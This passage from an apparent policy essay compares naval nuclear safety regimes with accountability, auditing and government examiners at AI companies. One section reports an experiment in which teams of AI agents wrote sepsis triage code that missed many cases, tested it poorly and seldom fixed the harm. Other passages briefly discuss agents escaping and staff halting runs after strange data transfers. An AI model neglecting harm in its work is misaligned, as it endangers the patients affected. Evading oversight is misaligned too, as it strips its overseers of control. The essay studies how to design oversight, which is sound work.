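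A jury convicted him in October 2022 of obstructing the commission and concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge imposed three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and remarked that Uber's former chief executive had not been charged. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

In December 2020, customers of the software company SolarWinds discovered malicious code in its updates, hidden there by hackers whom the American government linked to Russian intelligence. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's poor security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025.

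Sullivan's crime was concealment, and the claims against Brown concerned what he and the company had told the public. Neither man was pursued merely because his company had suffered a breach, but many security chiefs still took the cases as a warning. In a 2024 survey by the security company BlackFog, 70% of security leaders said that stories of personal liability had worsened their opinion of the role. In a survey by Fastly, another vendor, 93% of organisations reported changing their policies because of the risk to security chiefs, and 41% reported giving those chiefs a larger part in board-level decisions. If Fastly's figures are right, some security chiefs have gained authority because of the liability risk. Neither survey measured whether companies prevented more breaches or disclosed them sooner.

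### Judging the decision or the result

Psychologists have tested the effects of accountability by telling some people that they will have to justify their judgements. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability can improve thinking or make it worse. People think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. The audience must also care about accuracy and about how people reached their decisions. When people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to drift towards it. If they have already committed to a position, they tend to look for arguments to defend it.

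This is a reason to name the responsible person before a training run starts. An executive who becomes answerable only after approving the run, and who knows the chief executive wants it finished, is in nearly the worst position to think clearly.

It also matters whether people must justify how they made a decision or how it turned out. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Simonson and Staw had business students invest a beer company's money in a product that then sold badly. Students who expected to be judged on how they made decisions put less additional money into it than those who expected to be judged on results. An AI executive with a costly run that is going wrong faces a similar temptation to keep spending.

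A later experiment complicates this. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their accuracy, their methods, or both. Those who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for methods, and the gap grew with time. The methods group shared knowledge more usefully. Those who answered for both kept some of each benefit.

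The forecasters made many predictions and soon learned whether they were right. Some AI work is similar, such as deciding whether an alarm deserves investigation, and a company can reasonably score people on their results there. Serious accidents are too rare to judge people this way. Suppose a careful manager has a 1% chance of a serious incident each year and a careless one has a 3% chance. After five years, 95% of careful managers and 86% of careless ones will have clean records. If the two groups are the same size, about a quarter of the managers who had an incident will be careful ones. An investigator who looks only at results would clear most of the careless managers and blame some careful ones.

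### Diffused responsibility in people and in AI agents

Darley and Latané tested something close to Rickover's claim in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Each student in their experiment heard, over an intercom, another participant who seemed to be having a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. Fischer and colleagues (2011) reviewed later experiments and confirmed the effect, but found it weaker in dangerous emergencies. Odd log entries at an AI company rarely look like a dangerous emergency, so the effect may well be strong there.

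AI agents can show a similar pattern. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either a lone agent or a team of nine to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating only those 27 would cost (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient.

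With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's. The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. They also noticed the harm less often and, when they did, were less likely to try to fix it. Each agent on a team tended to keep to its own part of the code.

The researchers then had the manager agent make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Averaged across five Claude models, this raised the share of cases caught by about 26 points over the ordinary team, roughly to the lone agent's level. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help, as Rickover would have predicted. Appointing a lead had uneven results on two of the models, and adding a written safety specification made the approach more dependable.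 In a second task, recommending news articles, it was less clear that diffused responsibility explained the teams' worse results.

This is weak evidence about people. The agents had no careers to protect, did not get tired and had nothing to lose if patients died, so the experiment could not test whether fear of blame makes anyone more careful or more secretive. The safety lead also received a name, an instruction and extra authority together, so their effects cannot be separated. The result is directly useful to companies that run teams of agents, but for human organisations it mainly suggests trying an experiment in which only some engineering teams get a safety lead with power over the whole system.

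### Blame and the reporting of errors

People who expect punishment may hide their mistakes. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said than Done* (1996), Edmondson studied drug errors in hospital units and expected to find fewer in the better-led ones, but those units recorded more. She attributed this to their nurses feeling safer admitting errors. A company that judged managers by the number of reported incidents would therefore penalise some of its best managers.

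Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Nørbjerg, 2003) records 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The increase is too large to be explained by controllers making more mistakes, so most errors must previously have gone unreported.

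British banking has a milder form of the problem. The PRA found that firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment on a reference, and that employees were correspondingly sensitive about them. A manager who knows that one written warning could end a colleague's career may decide not to write it.

The usual reply is to protect honest reports while still punishing concealment and recklessness. American pilots can report a mistake to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If they file within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation, but not for a crime or an accident. An AI company could offer the same protection to an engineer who reports giving an agent too much access. The executive in charge would still be answerable if nobody acted on the report. Sullivan could still have been prosecuted under this approach, because he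 hid the breach.

The promise will not persuade everyone. An engineer may doubt that a manager will see the mistake as honest, particularly after a public disaster. A company's promise also does not bind a prosecutor. Denmark's reporting system had the advantage of legal backing.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on the person nearest to an automated system, even if they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's metaphor, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company that made it.

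In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking to turn off whenever its own system was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The remaining operator was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

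The operator was partly at fault, and the NTSB named inattention as the main cause. But the company had designed a job in which one person watched a mostly reliable machine for hours, a task people do badly. An engineer who approves requests from twelve AI agents has a similar job. If one agent deletes a customer's data, the approval will show the engineer's name, but it will be harder to find out who decided that one person could supervise twelve agents.

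One remedy is to hold the person who designed the job accountable as well. British regulators do something similar by focusing on senior managers, who can change staffing and systems. The company should also stay liable for the damage, since no engineer could pay for a major accident. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that a nuclear operator remains liable even for harm that outsiders cause if its own security was inadequate. They want AI companies to be liable for later misuse of their systems in the same way.

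### Who answers at AI companies now

In October 2024, Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as its "responsible scaling officer". Under the safety policy of that date, the officer and the chief executive together approve the training and release of models that might be dangerous. The officer also receives reports from staff that the company is breaking the policy. This is fairly close to Rickover's model, because the officer has both technical expertise and real authority. But Kaplan also helps lead the research that makes the models more capable, and a final decision shared by two people would have failed Rickover's test.

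Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a group of staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can overrule them. Google DeepMind leaves such decisions to internal governance bodies. In its framework of August 2025, xAI promised a "risk owner" for areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but didn't name anyone. None of these documents identifies who may decide, outside working hours, that a suspicious test can continue.

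The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes into more detail. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that accept that chapter agree to assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks:

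- oversight, for example by a committee of the board;
- ownership, by executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research;
- support and monitoring, by an executive who does not run those activities;
- assurance, by an internal auditor or an outside assessor.

Companies also agree to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns. Under this scheme, someone in Kaplan's position could own the risk, but someone else would have to monitor it.

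Rickover would probably have liked the independent monitoring and disliked the divided ownership. If the head of research owns the risk from training and the head of product owns the risk from release, each could reasonably assume the other was handling a model used only inside the company. The code allows a company to give the whole job to one executive but does not require it. Under the AI Act, the company pays any fines, and no regulator approves or disqualifies the people it names.

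No British law requires a company that trains an AI model to name a person who answers for it, although a bank that uses the model has senior managers who answer for the systems it relies on. In early 2026 the FCA was examining how those managers can meet their duties when firms use AI, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

### What a fair post requires

It is fair to blame a person for a decision only if they could have made a better one. That depends on their authority, what they knew or could have found out, how much time they had, and whether they could refuse.

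A safety officer whose advice the chief executive can overrule should answer for the quality of the advice, and the chief executive should answer for overruling it. The company has to record both the advice and the decision to overrule it, because people's memories of who objected tend to change after an accident. Rickover's insistence on written records serves the same purpose.

Information is harder to judge because a manager can avoid knowing things. Abarca could have asked for better evidence about the supplier, and it was his job to ask. OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026 had no obvious reason to suspect that colleagues knew more than they did, so it would be unfair to hold them to the same standard. Each can be judged by what a competent person in the same post would have checked, and a qualification helps to settle that in advance.

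If an engineer receives more requests in a shift than anyone could examine properly, whoever set that workload should answer for the approvals, unless the engineer hid the problem.

The responsible person must be able to refuse to approve a release or start a run, and to stop a run already under way. They should also be able to refuse the post if the company won't provide the staff to do it properly. A written right to refuse is not enough if people who use it lose their bonus. An outsider could check how often the responsible person has refused and what happened to them afterwards. An officer who has refused nothing in three years may have seen only good proposals, but it would be worth reading some of those proposals to check.

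These conditions place more responsibility on executives than on the engineers on watch, because executives have more authority and time and can demand more information. But an engineer who skips a check they had time to make, or who hides an alarm, also meets all four conditions and should answer for it.

Some duties will belong to nobody, and this will go unnoticed until an accident, as Redwood suspects happened with Anthropic's reward code. British banks must show in their responsibility maps that they have left no such gaps. An AI company could add a rule that any duty missing from the map belongs to the chief executive, who would then have a strong personal interest in finding the gaps before an accident.

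## Checking the operators from outside

A responsibility map records who is supposed to do each job, but not whether they do it. The naval regime sends outsiders to check, because a crew that has grown careless may not notice or may have reasons to keep quiet.

### The yearly examination

In 1979 every nuclear ship went through a yearly Operational Reactor Safeguards Examination, which lasted two to five days. A Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board of experienced nuclear officers came aboard to conduct it. The boards work for the fleet commanders, so a ship's captain has no authority over them.

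In Denton's account, the board reviewed every aspect of the propulsion plant, including radiological work, administration and training. The board watched the crew carry out casualty drills and routine operations, and its members interviewed operators to test their knowledge. The board grades the ship on a scale that runs down to unsatisfactory. A ship that fails normally has to retrain and face the board again, and the captain or the engineer officer can lose their job.

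The NRC also inspected civil plants and audited the requalification exams that utilities gave their operators. But plant crews did not run live casualty drills for its inspectors. The inspectors could confirm that operators had talked through an emergency procedure, but could not see whether the people on watch were able to carry it out, as a naval examiner could.

Crews know roughly when the board is coming and train hard for it, so the examination shows what they can do at their best. Even if the visit lasts five days, the board does not observe the crew on the other 360 days of the year.

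### Checks between examinations

Naval Reactors keeps representatives at the shipyards, laboratories and prototypes. They see the work every day but report to headquarters, so a local manager who is behind schedule cannot order them to overlook a fault.

Commanding officers write directly to the director, bypassing the admirals in between. These letters are a weak check on dishonesty, because a captain can leave out anything they want to hide. The letters are more useful for reporting problems that a captain can see but cannot fix, such as a pump that keeps failing. The director can also compare a letter with the examining board's findings on the same ship.

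The Navy checked its teachers too. At Nuclear Power School, senior staff had to sit in on an instructor's class every week, and consultants from a Naval Reactors laboratory monitored classes at random. Each instructor also took a written examination every year. These checks covered teaching, so a unit could do well on them while its staff cheated elsewhere, and no check of this kind exposed the cheating ring at Charleston.

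### Forged records on the Hampton

Submarine crews must analyse the reactor's cooling water every day, because bad water chemistry slowly corrodes the plant. In September 2007 a routine examination of the submarine Hampton found that sailors had skipped this analysis for at least a month and filled in the records as if they had done it. The Navy said neither the crew nor the public had been in danger. It first punished one officer and five enlisted sailors, and in late October it removed the commanding officer.

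The outside check exposed the forgery, but late. The ship's own officers, who were supposed to supervise the chemistry work, had not stopped it. Watching the crew would probably not have exposed it, since sailors who skip a test when alone will perform it properly in front of an examiner. Reading the records would not have been enough if the false numbers looked plausible. An examiner has to compare the records with something the forger did not control, such as the amount of testing chemicals used.

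This comparison could be easier to make at an AI company than on a submarine. Suppose engineers on watch must investigate each alarm and sign a note saying what they found. The company's software can record whether they opened the agent's logs and for how long. If 5% of the notes were signed without any investigation, a random sample of 60 would include at least one such note about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The access records would need to be stored where neither the engineers on watch nor their agents could alter them.

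### A hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In 2001 FirstEnergy ran Davis-Besse, a civil nuclear plant in Ohio. That August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to check for cracks in the nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. NRC staff thought Davis-Besse was likely to have leaks and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling stop in the spring, and the NRC agreed to let the plant run until 16 February 2002.

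In early March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found that acid in the leaking coolant had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the pressure.

Warning signs had been appearing for years. Rust had been clogging air filters inside the reactor building since 1999, and a photograph from April 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. That summer the plant's own quality auditors praised the engineers for cleaning the lid thoroughly, although the engineers had left some of the deposits on it.

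The NRC had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse throughout, but people rarely go near the lid while the reactor is running. The inspectors relied heavily on what FirstEnergy told them about the lid's condition, and the company later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC's inspections and ratings had given the agency an inaccurate and incomplete picture of the plant.

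The NRC had an inspector on the site and the legal power to shut the plant, but neither prevented any of this. Its inspector general found that a wish to limit the cost to FirstEnergy had influenced the decision to wait. An official who could halt a training run at an AI company would come under similar pressure, particularly if the evidence of danger was incomplete and the delay would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

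### Internal and hired auditors

An AI company could start with its own auditors. They know the systems, already have access, and can turn up unannounced on a night shift to see who is on watch. They should report to a committee of the board, because an auditor who reports to the head of research would be judging their own boss. But internal auditors can normally only recommend that work stop, and the praise for the cleaning at Davis-Besse shows how easily they can accept a colleague's account of a job.

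Hired auditors have more distance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They would get confidential access to model internals, training processes and governance records, and would interview staff. The full report would go to the board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public would get a summary.

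The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them. They can rule out significant deception only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. They recommend the first level, the best of current practice, for frontier developers generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An audit at either of these levels could therefore miss a determined forgery like the one on the Hampton.

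Interviews would test what engineers know, much as the naval board's interviews do, but an auditor would have to run a drill to see how they respond to an alarm at 3 a.m. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a milder check that focuses more on documents. Each developer would engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of its evaluations and risk reports.

Hired auditors also depend on the company for their fee. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, other ways of paying auditors, and rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. An auditor's main sanction is a bad report, which may worry investors and insurers but does not stop a training run.

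### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Explaining why, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). That reason applies to every safety report a company writes about itself.

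By November the evaluators had started work, with access that *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes as "employee-like". They are the closest any AI company has come to the Naval Reactors representative. Someone with an employee's access could learn how the staff actually work, including which checks they skip when busy, without waiting for a report. The paper also calls for legislation requiring embedded evaluators at frontier companies.

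Access does not bring authority, though, and a new employee at most companies can see a great deal but has little power to stop what they see. Anthropic also made the commitment voluntarily, so it could narrow the access after a disagreement. In a letter to Senate leaders that September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations argued that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as the companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

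An evaluator who spends years in the same office may also come to see things as the staff do. The NRC limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant for this reason. The drawback of rotation at an AI company is that a new evaluator might need months to understand the training system well enough to ask a good question.

### Government examiners

An unsigned proposal from November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would embed a team of federal examiners at each company that develops the most advanced models. It cites as precedents bank supervision, nuclear plants, and the Pentagon officials who work inside weapons factories. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models to test whether the safeguards match the risk and protect the models from theft. They would answer to the government, so they would not depend on a fee from the company they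 examine. But the proposal gives them no explicit power to stop work, and their tests would focus more on the safeguards than on the people who operate them.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The draft would let the government block dangerous models, so an evaluator who found something alarming could report it to officials with the power to act. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

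OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would give the government much less power. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the government's evaluator could not block a release, and that the company could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would then lose its influence over releases when it had the most models to examine.

The fullest plan, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would give each large developer a standing team of government examiners, like those the Federal Reserve assigns to the biggest banks, and have other government staff test the models. ARI wants both because each can expose a different failure. Testers may find that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while examiners may find that the company never tested for that threshold.

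Private verifiers could later take over part of the work, but only after the government had accredited them. Companies would pay verification fees into a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one company. In the final phase, each company would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review, which would give verifiers some reason not to be lenient.

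ARI comes closest to examining people's work in its rules on automated AI research. Companies would report what share of the AI's output a human had checked, and whether supervisors were given more than they could properly assess. Such a report could show that one engineer was approving the work of twelve agents. But the company would be reporting on itself, so an examiner should sit beside the engineer for a shift and time each approval.

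In an emergency, senior officials could order a company to halt development or withdraw a model. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The examiner on site could not issue such an order, but would have to report any imminent risk of severe harm immediately.

This may be fast enough to stop a release, but it's too slow to stop an agent that has already escaped. AISI's staff stopped their runs within an hour of noticing strange data transfers, and no official in Washington is likely to do better. Quick stops have to remain the job of the people on watch. An outside examiner can check that they have a way to stop a run quickly and know how to use it.

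Britain's inspectors have expertise but little power. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. A month later, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed what British regulation lacks, including legal powers to access models, independent verification and the power to stop.

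### An examination of the people on watch

Neither ARI nor the unsigned framework includes a live drill in front of the examiners, the part of the naval examination that Denton found missing from civil inspections. Such a drill would be fairly easy to add. A visiting board could pick a night without warning, stage the kind of fake data theft that a company would use in its own drills, and watch how the engineers on duty responded. The next day it could interview the same engineers and compare a sample of their signed notes with the software's records.

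The board would need to tell one senior person at the company about the drill in advance and keep that person from warning the team.

Finding examiners may be harder than designing the drill. Most of the people who could judge an engineer's response to a training run that goes wrong work at a few AI companies and own shares in them. Making them wait a long time before inspecting a former employer would protect their independence but leave fewer examiners available. The Navy fills its boards with officers from the same small profession as the crews they examine, and relies on a separate chain of command to keep them impartial. A government could do something similar by hiring engineers from the companies, making them sell their shares, and sending them first to inspect a company where they had never worked.

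## How good the naval safety record is, and what explains it

Examinations, watches and inspections are worth copying only if they make accidents less likely. The Navy's main evidence that they do is its operating record. *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years* (Jones, 2025) put the total in August 2025 at 273 reactors and more than 7,700 reactor-years. *Access anywhere, anytime* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) reports that the ships had covered over 179 million miles on nuclear power by April 2026. The Department of Energy claims that there have been no reactor accidents and that no release of radioactivity has harmed human health or the environment.

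### Doses and releases

The radiation doses of everyone the programme monitors added up to 340 rem in 2025, according to *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026). That is about 2% of the 1966 peak, although the Navy now has 17% more nuclear ships. The average dose was 0.006 rem in the fleet and 0.009 rem in the shipyards, while an American typically receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.

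An annual limit on radiation exposure quickly reduced the number of high doses. In 1966, 513 shipyard workers received more than 5 rem. The programme adopted 5 rem as its annual limit in 1967, and only one worker exceeded it that year. One person in the fleet exceeded it in 1968, and nobody has since. Federal civil regulation did not fully adopt the same limit until 1994. Local managers set even lower limits for individuals. Because they could meet these limits by spreading the same dose over more people, the programme also requires them to minimise the number of workers exposed.

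Part of the later improvement may come from a change in measurement. The fleet's total radiation dose fell from 669 rem in 2008 to 213 in 2010, while ships were switching to dosimeters whose readings exclude natural background radiation. Most of the dose comes from inspection and repair inside the reactor compartment, so the figures reflect shielding, water chemistry and maintenance planning more than the skill of reactor operators.

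Releases of radioactivity are also very small. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that all the ships and bases together have released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of shore in every year since 1971. A single submarine displaces harbour water containing more natural radioactivity than that. Beyond 12 miles, the ships have released up to 0.4 curie a year since 1973. The Environmental Protection Agency's own surveys of American harbours agreed with the Navy's results.

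### Who decides what counts

Programme staff write these reports and the director of Naval Reactors approves them. The programme also decides what counts as a "radiological incident", meaning a fault serious enough for headquarters to review. As performance improved, it widened the term to include smaller and smaller faults. This keeps people's attention on minor mistakes, but the reports acknowledge that it also prevents anyone from judging progress by counting incidents.

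A steadier measure is the Energy Department's rule that an external dose of 10 rem or more to one person requires a formal accident investigation. The programme says it has never had such a case. But some injuries fall outside the rule. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) describes a worker who had a radioactive particle stuck in one ear canal for about nine days in 1955 and lost 65% of the hearing in that ear. The worker won compensation, but the programme does not count the case as meeting the criteria.

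Since 2023 the programme has also excluded from its main table new radiation claims that veterans file with the Department of Veterans Affairs, because it considers the awards scientifically unjustified. In 2025 veterans filed 1,640 such claims and won 128. The programme may well be right about the science, since 89% of these claims involved lifetime doses below 1 rem. But an outsider would trust the table more if someone outside the programme had decided to exclude them.

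Outsiders have checked parts of the record. In 1983 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health found that the dose records at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard were complete and that unreported accidents were very unlikely. In 1991 congressional auditors reached a similar view of the programme's laboratories after a 14-month review. Both reviews are decades old, and neither was mainly about how crews operate reactors at sea.

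### What a clean record can show

If reactor accidents happen at random, at a constant rate *r* per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in *T* reactor-years is e^(−*rT*). This chance falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3, so 7,700 reactor-years without an accident put the 95% upper bound on the rate at 3 ÷ 7,700, or about one accident in 2,600 reactor-years. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no accidents would be less than about 5%.

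The true accident rate could be far lower, but the record alone cannot establish that. At the upper bound of one accident in 2,600 reactor-years, the 97 reactors now running would have an accident about every 27 years. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2017) reported 6,900 reactor-years in August 2017, so the fleet adds about 100 a year. At that pace, halving the upper bound would take another 77 years without an accident.

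The calculation also treats a 1950s prototype and a new submarine as equally risky. Naval and civil reactor-years are not quite comparable either, because a naval reactor spends much of its life at low power or shut down in port, while a civil one usually runs near full power.

With that caution, the civil record is a useful comparison. American civil plants have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years and had one famous core melt, at Three Mile Island. If civil and naval reactors were equally safe and one such accident happened somewhere in their combined 12,700 reactor-years, the chance that it happened at a civil plant would be 5,000 ÷ 12,700, or 39%. If the partial melting of fuel at the Fermi 1 plant near Detroit in 1966 is counted as a second accident, the chance that both were civil would still be about 15%. The absence of naval accidents is therefore weak evidence that the Navy runs reactors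 more safely than the civil industry does.

The Navy's advantage is clearer in radiation doses. Mueller and colleagues put the civil average for 2024 at about 0.06 rem per worker, roughly ten times the naval average. However, civil reactors are much larger, and the naval figure includes thousands of visitors who receive almost no radiation. Civil plants have also improved. They reported 279 overexposures to external radiation between 1971 and 1992 and none since, and the NRC found no event at a civil power plant in fiscal 2025 that met its criteria for an "abnormal occurrence".

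AI companies would have far less experience to count. If ten of them adopted a naval regime and went ten years without a disaster, the upper bound on the chance of disaster would be 3 ÷ 100, or 3% per company each year. The companies would therefore have to judge the regime by smaller failures.

### Army, Soviet and British reactors

The US Army ran its own reactor programme, with eight small plants that together operated for fewer than 100 reactor-years. On 3 January 1961 one of them, SL-1 in Idaho, exploded and killed the three servicemen on shift. They were reconnecting the central control rod after maintenance, which required lifting it about four inches. Someone lifted it about 20 inches, and investigators never established why.

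The men had been through the Army's training, and two of them were qualified operators. But withdrawing a single control rod could start the reactor, rods had been sticking for months, and no engineer was supervising the night shift. Better operators might have avoided the accident, but their mistake would have been harmless in a better-designed reactor. Designers have since generally required reactors to stay shut down even with the most powerful rod removed.

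If Army and Navy reactors had been equally safe, the chance that the only accident would fall in the Army's small share of the reactor-years would be about 1%. But people compare the Navy with the Army programme because the Army's SL-1 reactor exploded, so this figure overstates the strength of the evidence for the Navy's methods.

The Soviet Navy is a better comparison, since its nuclear fleet was also large. Its submarines had at least six serious reactor accidents between 1961 and 1985. In July 1961, a reactor on the K-19 lost its coolant, and the submarine had no backup cooling system. Eight of the men who improvised a cooling system died of radiation within weeks. Nine died after an accident in the K-27's liquid-metal reactor in 1968. At Chazhma Bay in 1985, workers refuelling the K-431 lifted the reactor lid too far with the control rods attached, causing an explosion that killed ten.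 If the two navies had been equally safe and had run their reactors for equally long, the chance of all six accidents being Soviet would be 1 in 64.

So luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The basic type of reactor is also an unlikely explanation, because most Soviet submarines used pressurised-water reactors too. But the Soviet Union built its early submarines in a hurry, left out safety equipment, relied partly on conscripts and divided responsibility among design bureaus, shipyards and the fleet. Any of these could have mattered more than how it trained its operators.

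Britain has the closest copy of the American system. Its first nuclear submarine, Dreadnought, used an American reactor, and the two navies have shared technology since 1958. The Royal Navy has had no reactor accident known to have harmed anyone, but there have been faults. In 2000 a cracked coolant pipe on HMS Tireless kept the submarine in Gibraltar for about a year, and the Navy recalled its other attack submarines for inspection. In 2012 staff found low levels of radioactivity in the cooling water of a test reactor in Scotland, and ministers did not tell Parliament for two years.

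The British record suggests that another country can adopt the American approach successfully, at least when it also gets the reactor design. It adds little statistical evidence, because British submarines have run for only about 800 reactor-years, estimated from their years in service. That puts the upper bound on the accident rate at about one per 270 reactor-years.

### Thresher and Scorpion

The US Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, with 228 people aboard, and counts neither as a reactor accident.

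USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive after a shipyard overhaul, killing 129 people. The Navy's court of inquiry thought a pipe joint had probably failed in the engine room and that seawater had sprayed onto electrical equipment, shutting down the reactor. Without propulsion, the submarine could not drive itself to the surface. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks, but ice had probably blocked the air lines. Bruce Rule, an acoustic analyst who studied the underwater recordings, later argued that an electrical failure had stopped the reactor's coolant pumps before any major flooding.

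In both accounts the reactor went into a protective shutdown, as its designers intended, and the shutdown helped sink the ship. The crew did not have enough time to restart it. The original procedure was written with too little regard for the danger of losing power at depth, and even a perfectly trained operator who followed it exactly might have lost the ship. Naval Reactors later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor and restore steam much faster.

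USS Scorpion sank southwest of the Azores on 22 May 1968 with 99 people aboard. The Navy never established the cause. Investigators and historians have suggested a torpedo accident, a battery explosion or flooding. No public evidence points to the reactor.

The Navy surveyed both wrecks several times up to 1998. According to Mueller and colleagues, no sample contained radioactivity from the fuel. The surveys found traces of cobalt-60 from the coolant systems in nearby sediment, at less than a tenth of the sediment's natural radioactivity. These results are good evidence about the strength of the fuel, but not about the crews.

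### The SUBSAFE programme

After losing Thresher, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding and make sure a submarine can recover from it. It covers the hull, the pipes and valves exposed to sea pressure, and the systems a crew needs to surface. The reactor remains the responsibility of Naval Reactors. Every part and repair within SUBSAFE's boundary needs written evidence, such as a test result or an inspection record, that the material and the work met the requirement. If the evidence is missing, the Navy treats the work as not done. Auditors check the shipyards and the ships. The manager responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a technical requirement without someone else's agreement.

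Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since 1963 it has lost only Scorpion, which had not completed its SUBSAFE work. At the old rate it would have lost about 21.

That comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the early losses involved primitive boats. Only three of the 16 came after the Second World War: Cochino in 1949, Stickleback in 1958 and Thresher. At that rate, the Navy would still have expected about ten losses in the 63 years since Thresher sank. Better navigation and the retirement of diesel submarines, with their large batteries and fuel tanks, probably prevented some of them, and SUBSAFE very likely prevented others. In 2005 USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the submarine surfaced and returned to port.

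We can compare accident rates before and after SUBSAFE began, but not for Naval Reactors, because its regime started with the first reactor. SUBSAFE works mainly by controlling materials, repairs and records, and much less by examining operators. An AI company that wanted to copy the best-supported part of naval safety might start with similar controls. It could refuse to begin a training run until someone had produced test results showing, for example, that the reward code had no access to the model's reasoning.

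### How much is due to people

*Statement of Admiral William Houston* (Houston, 2026) attributes the programme's success to a combination of experts, trained operators, technology and standards. Rickover also insisted that no single part of his system would work alone. Neither leader's claim helps determine how much safety operator qualification would add on its own.

The reactor design explains part of the record. The plants are simple and stable, and their fuel is strong enough to hold its radioactive products under battle shock, according to the Department of Energy. A submarine is also surrounded by seawater it can use for cooling. With such a plant, many operator mistakes would lead only to a shutdown and a repair.

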